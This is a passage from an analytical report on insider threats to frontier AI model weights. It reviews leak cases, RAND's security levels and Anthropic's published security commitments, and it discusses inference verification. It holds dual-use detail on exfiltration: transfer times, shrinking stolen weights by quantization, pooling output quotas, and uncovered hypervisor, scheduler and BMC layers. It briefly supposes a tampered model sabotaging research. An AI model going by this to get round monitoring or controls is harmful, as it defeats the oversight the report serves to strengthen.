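Famous cases can also make the danger look greater than it is, because the thousands of administrators who never steal anything go unreported. Estimating the rate of abuse requires knowing how many people had privileged access and for how long, but the NSA could not say how many of its people had such access.

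An invented example can at least show what is at stake in the dispute over the size of the excluded group. Suppose that an agency has 1,000 privileged administrators and discovers one serious theft in ten years. That is one theft for every 10,000 years of administrators' work. If the same rate applied at an AI developer and each person acted independently, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be:

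| People with access | If every theft comes to light | If only one theft in three comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 0.5–1% | 1.5–3% |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 18–26% | 45–59% |

The first row uses the group size that Habryka and the people he asked had expected, and the second uses his estimate of everyone who can reach the machines. A developer might reasonably tolerate the risk in the first row for a year or two, but probably not the risk in the second. As before, the calculation counts only people who could get the weights out.

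Employers would also find the motives in these cases hard to predict. Prosecutors said that Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA and that Teixeira wanted to impress friends on the internet. Snowden said he was acting for the public. None of these motives fits the calculation of profit and risk that NCC Group's reviewers relied on when they argued that Amazon's employees have no reason to want customers' data. Snowden and Schulte had both been in disputes at work shortly before they began copying. Managers can look for such disputes, but most people who have them don't steal anything.

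All three men held security clearances, but background checks did not prevent the leaks, partly because information did not reach the people who could have used it. When investigators renewed Snowden's clearance in 2011, they did not verify his earlier job at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there, who had complained about his conduct. Teixeira's background check turned up some negative information, but his unit never received it. The CIA's task force found that medical, personnel and security staff and line managers had sometimes failed to combine their separate warnings.

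This problem could be worse at an AI data center. A technician's employer, the building's operator, the cloud provider and the developer may each know something troubling about the technician, but privacy law or commercial caution may discourage them from sharing it.

### Infrastructure insiders at technology companies

Technology companies have had comparable cases. US prosecutors charged Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep Twitter running, with looking up the private data of more than 6,000 users in 2015 on behalf of Saudi Arabia. His job did not require him to see that data. He left for Saudi Arabia before he was charged. Like Teixeira, he could read the data in a system he had access to maintain, but a government had allegedly recruited Alzabarah.

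Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer with administrator credentials for the cloud accounts of Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment. In December 2020 he copied gigabytes of its data and changed settings so that the logs would soon be deleted. He then sent the company an anonymous ransom demand while working on the team responding to the theft. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison in 2023.

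Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, worked on software for the company's AI data centers. From May 2022 he copied confidential files about its AI chips and the systems that connect and manage them, while pursuing business ventures in China. Google discovered the copying in late 2023, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Of the three cases, his is the closest to what frontier developers worry about, though he took technical documents rather than model weights.

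The public record is probably even less complete for companies than for intelligence agencies, because companies can dismiss an employee quietly and have commercial reasons to do so. These cases also provide little evidence about off-books use, because the insiders took information and did not run unauthorized jobs. In a closer precedent, Russian authorities detained several engineers at a nuclear research center in Sarov in 2018 for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer.

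### Stealing documents and stealing weights

The intelligence leaks are an imperfect guide to the theft of model weights, partly because someone stealing weights may need to copy much more data. A thief who stops after one document can still do damage by publishing it, but an incomplete copy of a model's weights may be useless.

The time needed to move a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Suppose that a model's weights occupy 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits:

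- at 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes;
- at 100 megabits per second, it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

A developer that limits outbound traffic, as Anthropic has begun to do, can therefore stretch a theft from the length of a lunch break to almost two days. But the extra time is useful only if somebody responds before it runs out. The CIA took about 7,700 hours to learn of Schulte's theft, more than 170 times as long as the slower transfer, so a limit on network speed would not have saved the files. Limiting outbound traffic also does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so developers also need the physical controls that the NSA neglected.

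There is some direct evidence that size protects data. The CIA's network also held a folder of several terabytes with the finished versions of the agency's hacking tools. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because its size made it "harder to export." But the folder was also better protected than the files that leaked, so it is unclear how much its size helped. The upper estimate for the whole theft, 34 terabytes, and the amount of data that investigators found in Martin's possession are both many times larger than the model in the example.

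Weights are also harder to use than documents, since a thief needs the hardware to run them. This would discourage someone like Teixeira, who wanted to show off to friends. It matters much less to a government or a rival company, which would have the machines, or to a leaker who posts the weights online for others to run. A government or rival would also have good reason to keep its copy secret, so the developer could not count on publication to reveal the theft and might take much longer to notice it than the NSA or the CIA did.

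An AI developer can detect suspicious access more easily than an intelligence agency can. An agency has to let thousands of analysts search millions of documents, so unusual reading is hard to tell from diligent work. The NSA could not have investigated every document that an administrator opened in Hawaii. A model's weights are a small number of very large files, which programs load and hardly anyone needs to read directly. The developer can encrypt them, require a second person for any use other than loading, and treat any unexplained copy as an emergency. It can also investigate every attempt to copy them, provided that the administrator cannot tamper with the record of the attempt.

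## Which layers RAND's security levels cover

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which specialists often use to describe how well a developer protects its weights. A system at each level should be able to stop a corresponding class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has every control from SL1 and SL2.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
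|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
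| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus the help of a state | Routine operations of many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

"OC" stands for operational capacity. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the corresponding attackers, but one could only "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 stops most of them.

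### What the levels rest on

The levels are based mainly on expert judgment. Of RAND's 32 interviewees, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to reach the weights or get closer to them, and looked for real cases of each. They asked the experts how feasible each vector would be for each class of attacker, sent the draft scores back for correction, and held in-person workshops to debate them. Each published score is a rough average of the experts' opinions.

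The researchers then assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers could use the attack vector it guards against, and adjusted the results after further consultation. The real cases show that most of these attacks happen, but not that the recommended controls would stop them, because nobody tested whether an insider could still steal the weights from a company with all the SL3 controls.

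The experts mostly agreed about hacking and stolen passwords. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and insider recruitment, the attack routes that matter most beneath the application. Their opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3's controls would stop every attacker to the view that no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

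### How feasible the experts thought insider and physical routes were

A score of 1 means that one operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means a chance of more than 80 percent.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing, persuading or extorting an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained recruit in the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
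| Getting the company's own leaders to approve access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Extending illegitimate access, for example to higher privileges | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching a sensitive machine directly | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking a device's physical protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Compromising equipment or services the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
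| Compromising a vendor that holds sensitive information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These RAND scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 security. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defense, such as a tamper-resistant case, the scores assume the victim has that defense. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them.

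The OC3 column is a poor guide to what an infrastructure insider could do. It puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, and each score represents whichever member of the class is best at that attack. The score of 3 for reaching a sensitive machine therefore doesn't apply to a data-center technician, who already has physical access to it. The table has no score for the most important case here, an administrator who legitimately controls a hypervisor and decides to copy what is running on it.

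Some scores may also be out of date. The experts gave OC3 attackers little chance of breaking a device's physical protection, but they had in mind specialized devices such as hardware security modules. The 2025 attack on Intel and AMD processors was cheap. The attacker classes also depend on headcount and budget, and AI can now do some of the work of a hired expert, so an attacker with an OC2 budget may come to resemble OC3. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach the top level, warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources.

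### Layers against levels

The table shows where each layer first appears in RAND's detailed benchmarks, and which later measures do most against insiders.

| Layer | First level | Measure at that level | Later measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | SL1 | Limit access to the weights to relevant staff and log it | SL3: interfaces that make copying hard; approval by more than one person |
| Job scheduler | Not named | General rule of least privilege, from SL1 | SL3: two people approve changes to sensitive code |
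| Operating system | SL1 | Install updates, normally within two weeks | SL3: compare software with a trusted copy; SL4: use stripped-down systems |
| Hypervisor | Not named | None specific to it | SL3: share no machines with other organizations; SL4: confidential computing |
| Firmware | SL1 | Use devices with a hardware root of trust | SL2: keep firmware up to date; SL4: audit the source code of all hardware |
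| BMC | Not named | General firmware rules | SL4: remove communication functions that approved interfaces don't need |
| Storage | SL1 | Encrypt the weights | SL2: hold keys in a key management system; SL3: central storage, few people able to copy |
| Network | SL1 | Firewall; encrypt weights that cross untrusted networks | SL4: limit outgoing data in hardware; SL5: isolate the network completely |
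| Physical site | SL1 | Keep weights mainly in guarded cloud data centers | SL3: two locked or staffed barriers; SL5: nobody works alone |
| Suppliers | SL1 | Check the reputation of important software | SL2: review vendors' security; SL3: require security equal to the developer's |
| Personnel | SL1 | Basic security training | SL3: insider-threat program; SL4: stricter reliability checks for people with direct access to weights |

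SL1 covers most layers, but the early measures are aimed at outsiders. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that wants protection from its own administrators needs at least SL3.

Cluster engineers, cloud staff and hardware technicians have much of their power in the three layers that the benchmarks never name. RAND's researchers knew about the danger there, because their appendix of real cases includes hundreds of organizations that left Kubernetes administration consoles open to the internet without a password. It also describes flaws in Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across machines, that let attackers steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. But a security team has to work out for itself which general rules apply to a scheduler or a BMC. SL3 also incorporates a NIST standard for contractors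 who handle sensitive government information, and SL4 incorporates the US government's strictest general baseline for cloud services. A company that follows them may cover some of the gaps.

### Restricted interfaces to the weights

At SL3, even authorized staff lose the ability to read the weights directly. RAND gives them three alternatives:

- They can use services that the security team has judged hard to abuse, such as one that accepts only text and returns only the model's answer.
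- They can run any code they like in a secure environment that strictly limits how much data comes out.
- They can work without those limits on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

The benchmark allows up to 100 people to use the environment with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies. Nobody has permanent access, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights. Some interviewees thought the weights could not be secure unless the group with access shrank to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The limits count only people the developer authorizes to use an interface, whereas Habryka's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 covered everyone who could reach the machines.

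The limit on output works much better against one person than against a group. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. If the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could reduce it to 500 gigabytes by keeping only 4 bits of each, which RAND warns may preserve decent performance. One researcher would need 500 months, or almost 42 years, to remove that much, while 50 working together would need ten months.

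A conspiracy of 50 people is far-fetched, but an intruder who hijacked many accounts would have the same allowance. RAND also suggests capping total output at 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For this model, that cap is 20 gigabytes, while the 50 individual quotas add up to 600 gigabytes. A developer would therefore have to enforce the total cap as well as the quotas.

These interfaces are software, so the dependence argument applies to them too. RAND partly addresses this by requiring independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It requires two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Two layers that run on the same hypervisor both depend on the person who administers it, so the rule helps only if the developer doesn't count them as two independent layers.

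### Confidential computing and physical custody

At SL4, RAND stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware where security depends on them most. Confidential computing becomes a requirement at this level, "when available." It was one of two subjects on which the experts agreed overwhelmingly. They considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

RAND's SL4 benchmark requires that the key to the weights never leave the protected area, that only audited and signed code run there, and that this code output nothing except the model's answers. The hardware must also withstand physical attacks, which accelerators did not do in 2024. Intel and AMD still left such attacks out of their threat models in 2025, so a developer could run every model in Nvidia's confidential mode without meeting RAND's conditions for SL4.

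Physical requirements change just as sharply between SL2 and SL3. An ordinary cloud data center automatically satisfies the SL2 rules on guards. At SL3, the developer or a high-end security firm has to provide physical security, and the owner of the building is not allowed to. A developer that rents servers in Amazon's or Google's buildings would have trouble meeting this rule. SL3 also requires guards to sweep the site for intruders about every hour, and a search for unauthorized devices about once a month.

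SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's machines. No individual or pair may access them without further approval, and phones and laptops must stay outside the room. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4's isolation rules, though a more specialized service might.

Hardware must also limit how much data leaves an SL4 site, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. The 500-gigabyte copy would then take five years to leave the site. The experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The benchmark tests isolation with software that runs inside the protected area and keeps trying to contact the internet. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which are supposed to be disconnected, had about 300 unintended communications a year.

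The hardware supply chain is a weak point at SL4. The developer has to audit the source code of all the hardware it uses. RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap, which matches what Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about unaudited GPU firmware. At SL5, the developer makes its own hardware or buys it from suppliers that a highly reliable source, such as the national security community, has vetted.

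SL5 also requires the weights to be kept on a completely isolated network or inside a new kind of tamperproof device that would run the model without releasing them. Nobody may work on the system alone, and engineers may not connect an outside device to it, even to repair a critical failure. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach this level. The SL5 requirements also include an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US cryptographic standard that has only four levels.

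### Lone administrators, cloud staff and colluding groups

RAND does not treat these as separate classes of attacker. A lone administrator at the developer belongs in OC3, which covers insiders "within the organization" and gives a senior researcher as its example. SL3 requires background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or sensitive systems. Two people must approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule, and outside testers get employee credentials so they can act as insiders. The researchers were particularly worried about "break glass" access, which may give one person in engineering or the legal department every relevant encryption key for emergencies.

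Cloud staff fall under suppliers, and SL3 is unclear about whether they may have access to the weights. It bars third-party services from accessing the weights, yet it allows a developer to store them with a cloud provider on a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud. These rules are consistent only if the provider's administrators cannot read what they host. SL3 doesn't require confidential computing, or a design like Nitro, which might be enough. It therefore doesn't settle Habryka and Karnofsky's dispute over cloud technicians. SL4 is clearer, because it bars third parties from both the weights and the machines that hold them.

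The report lists collusion as a method of attack. A rule that two people must approve an action fails if both are dishonest, so SL4 requires more people or more time. For example, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that others can see it and object. Under SL4, the developer should also vet its investors and tell employees how to report suspicious access outside the company, including to the FBI if a senior official is involved. That would help against executives of the AI company. SL4's main protection against the team Habryka described, which works at a cloud provider and has executive backing, is the requirement for separate, closely guarded machines.

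### Theft and unauthorized use

RAND's report is about theft, so none of its security levels is designed to stop off-books use, though some of the controls would make it harder. At SL3, a sufficiently capable model should have no separate interface that escapes monitoring, and staff should sample sensitive interactions by hand. At SL4, protected hardware that runs only signed code would reject an engineer's private program.

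Limits on output are nearly useless against unauthorized use of the model. A gigabyte of plain text is roughly 250 million tokens, so the monthly quota that makes copying the weights slow would still let a researcher read the model's advice all day. The benchmarks also don't require a developer to compare its approved jobs with the power or accelerators in use, so a developer could meet SL3 as written and have no systematic way to notice an unapproved job.

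### What later work changes

RAND has since added a second scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July, covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It defines five insight security levels alongside the five levels for weights, and lists 44 attack vectors. It leaves the 2024 benchmarks in place, since a developer has to protect the underlying model's weights first and then add further measures. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

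An insight may be in a chat message, in a shared document or on a researcher's laptop, so the access held by administrators of those systems is as sensitive as the access held by people who run the storage for weights. Limits on outgoing data offer little protection, because a few lines of code may convey the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization, dividing people, information and systems so that few people know the whole. Participants in their study considered it highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs, to obtain ideas through people, partly because employees give them away in casual conversation.

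The most detailed new specification for securing weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a nonprofit task force that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft lists additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls and concentrates on those that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force thanks Clinton of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, among others, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement.

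It deals more directly with the layers that the 2024 benchmarks do not name. Training, inference and any other work that needs the weights take place in "weight enclaves," isolated areas that each occupy a single building and run only tested and signed code. The code restriction would also block many off-books jobs. The accelerator must block access from its host server, so a compromised operating system or hypervisor would not expose the weights. It must also encrypt its links to other accelerators and resist tampering.

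Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs don't prevent an insider from combining several permitted operations to extract data. The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help, and whether developers could still train a model across several sites.

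RAND has become more optimistic about one part of SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for protecting finished models against the most advanced states, and says developers can build such sites now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on mathematical proof for critical components. This does not necessarily contradict the task force's caution, because an inference site does a narrow job, while training and research require people to change code and inspect the weights. The design is evidence of what engineers think they can build, but a test on a working site would be stronger evidence.

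General data-center standards are further behind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that they rarely recommend enough protection against signals leaking from equipment, except at classified sites. It adds that monitoring tools designed for office networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that operators may hesitate to shut down a cluster after a break-in because idle accelerators are expensive. NIST has begun its own work with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI sites with supercomputing centers to identify threats and gaps. The draft does not set security levels that a company could claim to have reached.

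RAND may also be developing SL3 into a standard. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard." This could matter more than the work on SL5 for protecting against infrastructure insiders, because the levels begin to cover them at SL3, which is also where the position of cloud staff is least clear. A standard could explicitly include the hypervisor, the scheduler and the BMC, and specify which of their administrators a developer must be able to stop.

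## Which layers developers' published commitments cover

RAND's levels are not binding, so a developer's obligations depend on what it has promised in its own documents. Those documents mix commitments the company says it will keep, dated goals that may be missed or delayed, and descriptions of current practice. Anthropic has published all three about the security of Claude's weights, often side by side.

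Explicitly excluding a threat is different from leaving a layer unmentioned. Anthropic has said it does not promise that its ASL-3 Security Standard will stop sophisticated insiders, which is an explicit exclusion. A policy that never mentions hypervisors doesn't show whether the company protects them well, neglects them, or leaves them to its cloud providers.

### The ASL-3 controls

In October 2024, seven months before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for it. Most of the plan concerned staff accounts, staff devices and the software supply chain. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights, and nobody would keep permanent, highly privileged access.

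Some of the plan went deeper, requiring engineers to define new production infrastructure in code and the security team to review changes to it. That should leave a record when somebody sets up servers for an unapproved purpose. Anthropic would also audit its cloud settings, hire outside testers to simulate insiders, and plant fake model weights as bait. Since no one has a legitimate reason to open the fake files, any access to them would be a strong warning. The bait could catch a curious storage administrator as well as a hacker, as long as the administrator didn't know which files were fake.

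The plan covered hardware only narrowly. Its purchasing rules applied to employees' devices and accessories, not to servers. Its physical measures were searches for surveillance devices and intruders, and tests of physical security.

When the standard took effect in May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. The controls included the two-party approvals and limits on outbound data described earlier, as well as stricter procedures for changing systems and binary allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on a staff device.

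Anthropic updated this account in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking misbehaving AI models, alongside code review and sandboxing (running a model in a restricted environment). An appendix describes the protections against theft. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, the appendix lists ten controls:

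- two-party approval for access to the weights;
- hardware security keys;
- authorization of devices;
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts;
- rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations;
- limits on outbound data;
- division of the network into separate segments;
- restrictions on cloud storage locations;
- binary allowlisting;
- central monitoring that looks for unusual activity.

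Hourly re-authentication should end forgotten sessions in privileged cloud accounts, which addresses the weakness Schulte exploited at the CIA.

The ten controls mostly govern accounts, devices and network connections that a cloud customer can manage. A provider's technician does not need an Anthropic account to open a server, and a hypervisor administrator may never use a device that Anthropic authorizes. Limits on outbound data could still stop either person from sending the weights out over the network, but only if the limits apply to the route that person uses and that person can't change the settings.

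### Layer by layer

The table covers Anthropic's main published statements, including version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, and the goals it added in October.

| Layer | What Anthropic has published | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Two-party approval, hardware keys, authorized devices | Description, backed by a commitment to keep protections at least as rigorous |
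| Query logs | Monitoring of internal use, much of it by sample | Description |
| Job scheduler | No specific measure in version 3.4 or the ten controls; planned central records could cover it | Silence; a goal that may apply |
| Operating system | Approved software only, on staff devices | Description |
| Hypervisor | No specific measure in version 3.4 or the ten controls | Silence |
| Firmware and BMC | No specific measure in version 3.4 or the ten controls; platform security improvements planned | Silence; a goal that probably applies |
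| Storage | Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Description |
| Network | Outbound limits, segmentation, approved locations for privileged operations | Description |
| Physical site | Sweeps for intruders and surveillance devices; data-center security improvements planned | Non-binding plan from 2024; goal |
| Suppliers | Security controls at partners equivalent to Anthropic's own | Description from 2025 |
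| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Robust controls | Commitment from 2025 |
| Insiders with such access | Out of scope | Exclusion |

The gaps in Anthropic's published commitments are in the middle of the stack, where administrators have the most power over a running model. RAND's 2024 benchmarks also omit the scheduler, the hypervisor and the BMC. Because of these gaps, outsiders can't hold Anthropic to anything specific at those layers. The gaps don't show that Anthropic neglects them, since a company that writes its policy around attackers and outcomes has little reason to name individual layers.

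### What the August report excludes

According to ai.rud.is, the August report describes ASL-3 protections as covering cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. The protections still exclude sophisticated insiders and states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that it doesn't meet the higher standard of stopping these attackers, and said no other frontier developer does either.

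That comparison is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, because a company with unusually good defenses has reasons to keep quiet about them. It is also weak evidence about defenses against infrastructure insiders, because a developer that can't stop a leading intelligence agency might still stop one disgruntled engineer, which is much easier.

The blog reports three trends that Anthropic expects to make protection harder:

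- New computing capacity comes from several providers whose security is unevenly developed, which gives attackers more places to try.
- Models improve faster than defenses mature, so capable adversaries become harder to stop.
- Stricter customer checks and defenses against copying a model through its answers make legitimate-looking routes more expensive, so theft becomes relatively more attractive.

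The remark about providers is close to Habryka's argument that weights are only as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic does not say any particular provider is weak. But if security varies among the sites where Claude runs, a list of company-wide controls describes Anthropic's overall approach better than it describes the protection at a given rack.

The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it unacceptable that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2, an internal-only model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and thezvi thought its theft would be extremely bad. The criticism has force because Anthropic justified the 2025 exclusion partly by the limited harm a thief could do with the models of that time. Keeping Model 2 internal reduces the risk of misuse by customers but not the risk from the engineers who run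 it.

### What version 3.4 promises and what it recommends

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keep the risks from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, dropped that approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer pauses to build better safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

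Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are far stricter than ASL-3 for AI that can automate research. A developer should be able to make a strong case that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. These insiders include contractors, the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. The case has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for unauthorized changes to models.

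Unlike the earlier commitments, this recommendation covers the people the 2025 footnote excluded, and it addresses misuse of a model inside the company as well as theft. Anthropic expects developers to need an internal usage policy, with compartmentalization, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop even the chief executive from getting around it. The recommendation doesn't name hypervisors or firmware, but a developer could hardly make the argument convincingly without considering who controls them.

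Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendation unilaterally. Its own plan for the same capability is to keep comprehensive records, use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by insiders, and complete ambitious security research projects. These measures might detect an insider, but Anthropic does not promise in the plan that an insider with full access would fail.

The recommendation could still become binding on Anthropic in two situations, which an appendix sets out:

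1. Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then require a strong argument along the lines of the industry recommendations, and delay development and deployment as needed while it keeps a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It would then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it could.

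Neither applies if several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic redesigned the policy to handle this situation, which is likely to be common in a competitive industry. Anthropic would still have to publish its risk assessment and could choose to stop, but the policy wouldn't require it to stop even if a cluster engineer could steal the weights.

For a model that can automate research, the recommendations also call for security roughly at RAND's SL4, enough to resist the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to defend their weights against one another. This affects the dispute over cloud providers because, if Google belonged to such a regime, Anthropic would not need to defend Claude's weights against Google as a company, even though Google hosts them. That makes sense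 if the main danger is a reckless actor with no safeguards, but it is less reassuring if the worry is that one company could use a rival's model to gain power. The separate recommendation on insiders refers to a developer's "employees and contractors," so it may not cover a cloud company's technicians either.

The firm commitments in version 3.4 are mostly about disclosure. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to either keep its practices in line with the safeguards described there or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic may therefore drop or weaken any of the ten controls in the August report, but it would have to disclose the change if it were noteworthy. Readers might not learn of the change for months.

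### The roadmap after October 19

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains the company's more concrete security plans. Version 3.4 describes them as public goals against which Anthropic will grade itself, not hard commitments. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added goals to the roadmap for data-center physical security and platform security, citing its growing data-center construction and bare-metal deployments. Its earlier published goals covered the lower layers much less.

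"Platform security" ordinarily covers firmware and BMCs as well as the operating system, and Anthropic is responsible for more of that work on bare metal. The change therefore comes more from a shift in who runs which layers than from a new view of insiders.

Both additions belong to a broader goal, "leveling up across the board," due on July 1, 2027. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of the security improvements on its list, so it could count the goal as met with some of the physical or platform work unfinished.

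Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the physical and platform work is several months later. If the capability arrives that early, Anthropic may have to protect far more valuable weights before it has finished securing the machines that hold them.

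### An isolated environment without the physical part

The roadmap's "moonshot" projects explore much stronger security than Anthropic has today. When it set the goal in February 2026, the company listed seven candidates, which Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves. Three of them bear directly on infrastructure insiders:

- a study of whether confidential computing could cover the whole life of a model's research and development;
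- a trial in which researchers would use programming interfaces for all work with models, including training, and never handle the raw weights;
- continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs.

By April, Anthropic had chosen two other projects: a small mock research environment under extreme security, and a method for proving which weights produced an answer. The plan for the environment included isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and similarly strict physical controls.

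In May the company postponed the first phase of that project from May 15 to September 30 to focus on its broader security improvements. It had also become skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. This doubt is significant because RAND lists complete network isolation as one of the two ways to protect weights at SL5.

Anthropic reported on October 19 that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to change so that it could work without outside connections. It "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls" because it prioritized other work. Anthropic nevertheless judged that it had broadly achieved the substantive parts of the project.

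That judgment is reasonable if the main question was whether researchers could work under such restrictions. The prototype is much weaker evidence about protection against people with physical access to the machines. An isolated network stops a hacker elsewhere from reaching a server, but it doesn't stop a technician in the room. Because this was a goal rather than a commitment, the company could leave out one announced component and still mark the project as broadly achieved.

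Anthropic has begun putting controls from the prototype project into production and plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. Starting with inference is sensible because it is more repetitive than research and easier to isolate. Training clusters and the engineers who run them will probably remain harder to isolate.

### Inference verification

The other project addresses an insider or intruder who alters the weights instead of stealing them, or makes a server run a different model. Staff and customers would still get fluent answers, but the changed model might sabotage research or favor the person who installed it. Limits on outbound data would not help, since the attacker doesn't need to send any data out.

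Anthropic first called its solution "provable inference." The aim was to sign a model's outputs so that anyone checking them could attribute them to a specific set of weights. The company now uses the broader term "inference verification," because it sees several ways to establish that the stream of tokens is genuine. A general scheme could work as follows:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the approved weights and keeps a trusted copy.
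2. The inference server attaches a cryptographic signature to the tokens it produces. A program that receives them can detect whether anyone altered them on the way.
3. A separate checking system selects answers at random and runs the same prompts through the trusted copy.
4. It tests whether the trusted copy could plausibly have produced those answers. It can't simply demand identical text, because models usually choose tokens partly at random and different chips round numbers differently.
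5. If an answer doesn't fit, someone investigates the server that produced it.

A signature alone does not identify the weights. If an insider loads a different model on a server that still holds the signing key, the server may sign that model's answers too. The comparison in steps 3 and 4 addresses this. Alternatively, a protected chip could measure the weights before releasing the signing key.

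Anthropic says its prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures have caught one extremely rare, harmless integrity fault. This is useful evidence that they can reveal a real discrepancy, but the fault was accidental, so it didn't test whether they would expose an insider trying to avoid detection.

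If the checking system samples answers, the number it must check depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose that a fraction f of answers come from altered weights and that the checker recognizes every altered answer it examines. With n random checks, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

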